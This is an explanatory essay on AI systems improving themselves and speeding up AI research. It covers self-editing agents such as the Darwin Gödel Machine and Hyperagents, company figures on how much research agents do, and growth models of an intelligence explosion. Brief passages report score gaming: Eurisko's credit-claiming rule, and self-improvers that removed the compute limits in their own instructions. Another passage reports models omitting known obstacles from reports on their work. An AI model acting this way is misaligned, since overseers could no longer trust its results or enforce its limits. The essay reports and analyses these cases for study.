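Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, has a description of its own code, hardware and goal. To avoid bad changes, it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of its code would serve the goal better than continuing to search, and makes the rewrite only if it finds one. The rewrite can replace the search procedure itself, so in theory the machine can become better at improving itself.

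In practice, such proofs are not feasible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI agent that writes code. The tool may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) relied on trial and error instead. They wrote a short program, the "improver", that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest score. They then had the improver work on its own code, while the language model stayed the same. They scored each version of the improver by the average quality of the solutions it produced for a set of test problems.

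In the main test problem, the solution has to predict labels for strings of ten binary digits. Each label depends on whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even, and some examples have the wrong label. Average scores rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A program may therefore need a certain level of ability before its changes to itself do more good than harm.

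The refined improver also beat the original on five problems that were not used to refine it. On one, which requires satisfying many logical conditions at once, the original scored 21% and the refined version 75%. On another, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. The refined version was clearly better at improving other programs, but it is less certain that it was better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does well on the test problems need not be good at rewriting its own code.

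### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has produced the best-known practical results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, divide the work between people, who define what counts as better, and the system, which finds out how to achieve it. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

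1. It picks an earlier version from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It asks Google's Gemini models to suggest edits.
3. It runs the edited program and scores it.
4. It stores the new version with its score.

AlphaEvolve used this method to find a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer for about 75% and beat it for about 20%.

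Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also reports that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine used heavily in training Gemini an average of 23% faster. That routine is only one part of training, so the whole process became about 1% shorter, which would save roughly a day on a three-month run.

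AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so an AI system improved the process that makes its own underlying model. But a model that costs 1% less to train is no better at finding the next saving. The saving would improve AlphaEvolve itself if Google spent it on a stronger Gemini, because Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models. A single 1% saving would have very little effect, though. AlphaEvolve would have to find about 110 such savings a year, or one every three or four days, to match alone the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

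Later systems use the same method to search for bigger changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes one system that looks for new algorithms for training language models and another that looks for new neural network designs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 edits itself more directly. It starts with one simple coding agent, which can edit its own scaffolding but not its language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent analyses records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and archives it if the copy can still edit code.

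Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a more precise editing tool and started to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

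When an agent is chosen as the best of many by its scores on a set of tasks, those scores overstate its ability, so its scores on other tasks are a better guide. The agent that developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent. The agent that developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks compared with the original agent's 20%. The improvements also remained when the agents used a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

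In one control experiment, the original agent made all the changes. Results improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system, in which improved agents made the changes, got further, which suggests that agents that had become better programmers were also better at improving agents. In another control, the system kept only its latest version, and a single bad change made later improvements harder. The full system avoids this problem by keeping an archive of earlier versions. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents.

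The starting agent was deliberately basic, and much of the gain therefore came from catching up with existing agents. The final agent roughly matched the best openly available, human-designed agent that had been independently checked, but was still behind companies' private ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have overtaken them.

Successors have mostly changed how the system chooses which agents to build on. An agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates each agent together with its descendants. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that makes this choice without task scores. Its agents inspect the code of many different modifications and combine the compatible ones.

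### Getting better at improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine works because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. Improving at writing poetry would not help it do that. A step that the agents cannot edit turns test results into an instruction for the next change.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by combining the code that does the task and the code that makes changes into a single program that could edit all of itself. The program did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine at programming. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, with 71% accuracy on new papers, compared with 63% for an agent designed by people. The first version scored zero on this task, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

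During these runs, the system wrote itself a performance tracker and a memory. In one note in the memory, it recorded that version 55 was accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step was to combine the two. When a later version overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers, the system recorded that too.

Zhang and colleagues then measured whether the system had become better at making changes. Their measure is

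improvement@50 = test score of the best of up to 50 new agents − test score of the starting agent

The code that makes the changes stays fixed during the test, so the result depends only on the skill it already has. The task was to grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, which were not used in the earlier runs. Over five runs, the original improver had a median score of 0. An improver that had developed on paper review and robot training scored 0.63, and it scored 0.62 when transferred without the agent it had been improving. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0, even after people had adapted that system to paper review and robot training.

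This is direct evidence of recursion, and stronger than anything from the earlier systems. However, the advantage seems to have been a head start. In a longer test, a fresh system and an experienced one could each keep editing itself for 200 rounds. The fresh one reached 0.61 and the experienced one 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system also gained less when it began with a good grading program that people had written, raising accuracy on the full test from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

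It is also unclear how much these systems gain, because improved agents often use more compute on each task, which raises scores by itself. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison with equal compute budgets, in which programs that evolved their own scaffolding did not consistently beat a simple system that spent its compute on the problems directly. Their gains also carried over poorly to new tasks. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress may come from extra compute, since making several attempts and picking the best uses more of it.

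### Why the improvement levels off

Each of the working systems left something important unchanged:

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed | Did it become better at making changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its rules of thumb | Lenat's role in sifting the results | Unclear |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Code that calls the language model | The model and the test problems | Yes, for other programs |
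| AlphaEvolve | Code that the user marks, including part of Gemini's training | The search procedure and the score | Not measured |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model, the tests and the way of choosing agents | Apparently, in programming |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the code that changes it | The model, the tests and, in the main runs, the way of choosing agents | Yes, but mainly as a head start |

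*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) shows mathematically that if a program can reach only a fixed set of changes, and quality has an upper limit, returns must eventually diminish. A program can escape this only if the set keeps growing enough to allow further gains. For example, an agent that writes itself a new debugging tool may then find repairs it could not have found before. The result does not establish how soon the gains run out, so a program could improve a great deal first.

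New scaffolding cannot supply knowledge or reasoning that the language model lacks. Zhang and colleagues call this an inherent limit of their system and left retraining the model for future work because of the cost. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a later system called SIA updates its scaffolding and its model's weights together, and does better than when it changes the scaffolding alone.

In a larger attempt, A-Evolve-Training, Chen and colleagues had an AI system run the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the method, started training runs and decided what to keep, with no human involved. The resulting model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the top human entry. Self-improving programs are therefore no longer necessarily limited by a fixed model.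 But the leaderboard measured the trained model's performance, not whether it could run the next round of training better.

A program that improves against one test may get better only at that test. *Hyperagents* partly overcame this by carrying a skill from paper review and robot training to mathematics grading, although each task still had its own score. *MetaRSI / RSI2* looked at 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on a target that a machine could check, such as software tests or an answer key. Nearly all of them also used a fixed procedure for making improvements.

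Some newer systems change the test as the agent improves, so that it doesn't become too easy. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, develops agents and their evaluators together. But a person or program still has to decide whether the new test is a good one, which is especially hard for research ideas. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals and consistently overestimated how sound they were.

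**Gaming the score.** Eurisko's credit-claiming rule was an early case of a program raising its score without doing better work. Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote the Self-Taught Optimizer's limits on computing use into the improver's own instructions. Later versions of the improver removed those limits, so the researchers moved them into the scoring program. Programs can also fit the score too closely without any obvious trick. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design detectors that monitor a language model. The engineers had to work out why results on held-out test data were worse than the scores AlphaEvolve had been raising.

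Separate tests that the program never sees can reveal the problem but do not prevent it. A-Evolve-Training is one encouraging case. Partway through, its internal score reached record highs while its results on the outside test stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. It could do so only because it had an outside result to compare with.

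**Training on unfiltered output.** A model that learns from its own writing can lose variety and accuracy, a process called *model collapse*. Suppose a model uses a certain rare phrase in one out of every 1,000 sentences, and its successor learns from 1,000 of its sentences. The chance that the phrase appears in none of them is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, the successor has no example of the phrase to learn from and will probably never use it. The same applies to rare facts and unusual ways of solving a problem. Each further round can lose more of them, and later rounds don't recover them. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output degenerated in this way.

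Later research has largely shown how to avoid this form of collapse. Developers can mix in human data, or keep only the output that passes a check, which is better than the model's average output. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already produce better training data for their successors by working longer on each answer.

But checking the answers does not guarantee stability. In one set of experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, a model learned to write code from a reliable right-or-wrong signal. Its success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero. In another set, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55%, because the models were mostly rewording their existing answers. A single outside check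 in the third round was enough to make the answers change more again. Practical systems can always include some outside checks or fresh data, but nobody has yet established the minimum they need.

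## How much of AI research do AI systems do today?

Most of the self-improving programs in published experiments could not change the language model they ran on. Inside AI companies, researchers and AI agents work on the models themselves with far more computing power, and some companies now publish figures on how much of that work the agents do. The easiest figures to collect measure activity, such as the amount of code that AI writes. These are the weakest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because an agent could write most of a company's code without making the next model arrive any sooner.

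### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

This figure measures who writes the code but not who decides what to write. If an engineer describes a change in two sentences and Claude turns them into 300 lines, all 300 count as Claude's. The figure also counts a line in a new training method the same as a line that moves a button on a web page.

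Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. To work out what this implies about research, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he applied implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). That is a big assumption, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

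In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure of who does the research. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on how well Claude judges its own contribution. The increase is probably too large to be only rating error, but the exact share is unreliable.

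Anthropic also tests its models by giving them code that trains a small AI system and measuring how much faster they can make it run. Successive Claude models have raised the speed-up from about 3 times to 52 times. This is a real research skill, but the savings are much smaller on code that engineers have spent years tuning. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's training, which shortened the whole process by only about 1%.

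### How often agents finish the job at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

The company updated its figures in November. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Russian technology site iXBT gives further results in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rates vary widely with the type of work:

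| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An agent that monitors a training run and reports failures saves a researcher a lot of tedious work, but it doesn't decide what to train.

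These estimates come from everyday use, so they cover the messy work that laboratory tests leave out, but they have weaknesses that a controlled test would avoid. In OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are likely to include many of the more open-ended ones. In the six months before that report, people had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for work that agents finished on their own.

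OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. At the rates in the table, an agent whose tasks were half monitoring and half writing code to serve models would succeed 52% of the time. If its users learned to give it four monitoring tasks for every coding task, its success rate would rise to 68%, even though it had not improved at either. Conversely, if researchers hand over harder work as the agents get better, the overall rate will understate the improvement.

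Researchers are using the agents much more. According to iXBT, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount. These choices were hypothetical, but the amounts are large for people whose experiments depend on scarce computing power.

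### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on two new models, on 17 November 2026. In passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. The other model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach the threshold for "High".

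The rating comes from the company's rules for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. Models rated High need adequate safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

For self-improvement, the 2025 framework sets the High threshold at a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating is therefore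 a claim that it can assist researchers, not that it can design its successor alone.

OpenAI used five tests to assess this. In the first, the model has to find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, using the code and logs. In the second, it has to write a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip. The other three involve training a small language model in less time, improving an already trained model on a fixed budget, and building a system that makes accurate predictions from competition data. Mowshowitz calls the improvement on the small language model test huge, but thinks the tests give a good enough picture only when combined with experience of using the model internally. All five have a right answer or a measurable score, so they provide little evidence of whether the model can choose a good research question.

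### Research without an answer key

A team at Princeton University, with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this harder part of research in July 2026. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and $3,000 of credits per question to do the research and write a paper. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent follows a study that people have already done but it can't find online.

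The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. After more than a hundred hours with the agents' logs, the team reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents suggested some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but abandoned those directions based on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and changed their approaches little after that. When AI reviews pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing results.

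The agents also used less than half of their credits, stopped hours before the deadline and ignored limits on the paper's length. Developers could probably fix some of this with better scaffolding or more training. It looks harder to teach agents to tell whether a disappointing result comes from a wrong idea or from bad data.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents ran on models that developers have since replaced. Still, the verdicts were not close, and the experiment is better evidence about research judgement than a test that a computer can mark.

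OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of work. According to iXBT, those in post-training and safety said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although AI helped carry them out. The division was less clear in pre-training, where researchers developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

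Researchers outside OpenAI disagree about what comes next. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see results that outsiders don't, but they also work where enthusiasm for rapid progress is common. The interviews took place in 2025, before the agents described here, so they are better evidence of what researchers expected than of how much AI does now.

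### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task much sooner than a person would.

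The length of task an AI system can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An employer who needs work to be right most of the time would therefore have to divide it into far smaller pieces than the 50% figure suggests.

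Horizons then grew very quickly. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The newest values show that models have reached the limit of the test, so we can't tell from them whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks METR's chart gives the wrong impression of real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark implies. On OpenAI's own work, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart predicted.

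OpenAI's November figures support his view of present ability. Its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on everyday research was probably no more than a few hours. Several months earlier, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take people while METR times people doing them, but that difference alone can't easily explain such a large gap. Benchmark tasks also come with complete instructions and an automatic check, whereas a task inside a company may depend on a decision made in a meeting last month and never written down.

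The benchmark is still useful for comparing models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite single measure because it concentrates on the coding and research tasks that matter most for AI improving AI. Naam's criticism applies most strongly to reading the hours literally, as if a 16-hour horizon meant a company could hand two days of any researcher's work to an AI.

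### Why more code does not mean equally more progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which people spend four writing code and six waiting for experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If agents make the coding eight times faster, it takes half a week and the whole project takes six and a half weeks, which is only about one and a half times as fast as before. Even instant coding would leave six weeks of other work.

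OpenAI also says of its own figures that as agents take over what they do well, the remaining tasks take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace. Computing power is another limit, because a team with five times as many ideas for experiments can't run them all if its share of the chips has stayed the same. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025.

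Easier coding also changes which programs people write. A researcher who once wrote only the most important analysis program may now ask for ten, and the tenth is unlikely to be as valuable as the first. Some work that looks finished also has to be redone. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because their completed assignments can contain errors that take a lot of correcting. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI says that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

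Researchers' estimates of how much faster they work cannot replace measurements of progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its wording and its imprecise questions.

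### Are better models arriving faster?

The most direct way to look for a speed-up is to track how capable the models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The second figure is about 17% higher, but it may not reflect a real increase because the versions and periods differ. On these figures, the leading models have improved at a fairly steady rate while agents have taken over a great deal of work at OpenAI.

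We can't tell how much AI contributes to research from the rate of progress alone. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a steady rate might have slowed without the agents' help. A faster rate could also have other causes. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise almost twice as fast in the spring of 2024, when Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. The METR assessment that Salvaggio cites, published on 5 November, provides more detailed evidence. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 key staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025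 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speed-up. It attributes most of the present speed-up to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

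These findings contradict Anthropic's September statement less than they seem to. Suppose the company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19. METR's uncertain estimate is that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If so, the company would gain about 11.8 points a year without AI, which means AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast, a large effect but not a doubling. The September statement may also have been too cautious. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, after reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, thought the public one understated the acceleration.

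**Reasons to doubt the doubling.** METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so it may exaggerate the overall gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released and outsiders can't test.

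Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's redactions to METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, though he said it was hard to tell by how much, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

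The two versions of the index may also measure somewhat different things. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and multi-step agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on progress in mathematics. If so, AI could be improving faster at the skills that AI research needs most without much change in the broader index.

Mowshowitz finds METR's conclusion convincing but suggests that Anthropic may also have improved faster because it was catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, and their latest models are now about level. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the leader for a while by gaining resources or turning to areas it had neglected, so this could explain part of Anthropic's increase even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents just as heavily, so if the agents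 were the main cause, its models should be improving much faster too. The 16.4 points a year in its own index are at most a small sign of that.

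## Does each round of improvement make the next one faster?

According to METR's uncertain figures, AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. This could be a one-time gain, like the one from buying better computers, or the first of many. More gains will follow only if the extra progress produces AI systems that speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have a standard equation for comparing these two effects, and most recent work on the subject starts from it.

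### The growth model

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that when A doubles, a given level of ability takes half as much compute. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology in general, which Ord and others apply to AI:

increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The result depends mainly on the two exponents:

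- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. In practice they duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is usually lower. At 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 52%.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers keep A growing by the same percentage every year. At 0.5, their percentage growth falls by 29% each time A doubles.

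If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows over time for any β above zero, and companies can keep it steady only by continually hiring more researchers.

This changes if AI does all of the research. When A doubles, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

increase in A per year = constant × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

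Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the *returns to research effort*. The threshold is r = 1.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises by about 7% with each doubling of A, because 2^0.1 is about 1.07, but if λ is 0.4 and β is still 0.5, the growth rate falls by about 7%. The table shows how long each doubling takes in both cases if the first takes a year.

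| Doubling of A | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| 5th | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| 10th | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| 20th | 3.2 months | 44.8 months |

After two doublings, the cases are less than two months apart, so rough measurements could not distinguish them. In the first case, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many fit into about 15 years, a finite-time singularity. For most of those years, it would still look like ordinary progress.

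Here r always means λ ÷ β. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, so the same two cases have an r of 1.1 and 0.9 in Ord's paper. The threshold is 1 in both versions, but the numbers are not otherwise comparable.

This r shows only whether growth speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. A λ of 0.06 and a β of 0.05 also give an r of 1.2, but the growth rate then rises by less than 1% with each doubling.

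An r below 1 does not rule out an intelligence explosion in the looser sense either, because switching to artificial researchers could hugely increase the supply of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents working on research tasks used about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

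Suppose that 2 million artificial researchers take over from 5,000 people, a 400-fold increase. Even with a λ of 0.4, progress becomes 11 times as fast. It then slows by 7% with each doubling of A, but A would have to double about 35 times before progress returned to its old pace.

That calculation is probably too generous. It leaves out the compute that experiments need, and Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth of only a few per cent a year. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available. But if full automation greatly increases the labour available, the size of that increase could matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

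### Estimates of the returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, is the best-known evidence that steady progress takes ever more research effort. It provides strong evidence that β is above zero in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, but r can still be above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues show that when technology grows steadily, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. So r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, which means that research effort doubled only about four times over the same period, so r for chips is about 5.

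So a fall in productivity is compatible with rapid acceleration if better chips could do the research on the next ones, even though it looks like strong evidence against an explosion. But the figure of 5 is too high for this purpose. Bloom and colleagues measured effort in dollars, which paid for equipment as well as people. An explosion driven by software alone would have more artificial researchers but about the same number of chips, which lowers r, as Chan and colleagues note.

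According to Noah Smith's blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is reasonable, but here too an explosion remains possible, because ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1.

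For AI research, Chan and colleagues use estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields in 2025. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three subfields, r could easily be below 1.

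Chan and colleagues then calculate what would happen if AI took over all the research and no other bottleneck appeared. Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, when duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. Ord's version of the equation does not allow a λ above 1. The most likely explanation is that something else was growing along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computing power was also growing, and that some of the progress credited to better methods may have depended on it. For example, the transformer,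 the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but small gains with little. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would be lower than the historical estimate.

The choice of λ matters even if the estimate of r is right. Keeping r at about 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to 23. With a λ of 0.5, it takes 44 months.

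The estimates of r could also be too low for other reasons. Most leave out gains from post-training and scaffolding. They also treat greater ability as equivalent to more researchers, although one brilliant researcher may solve a problem that any number of mediocre ones could not.

The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of artificial researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. Running costs may have fallen faster. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

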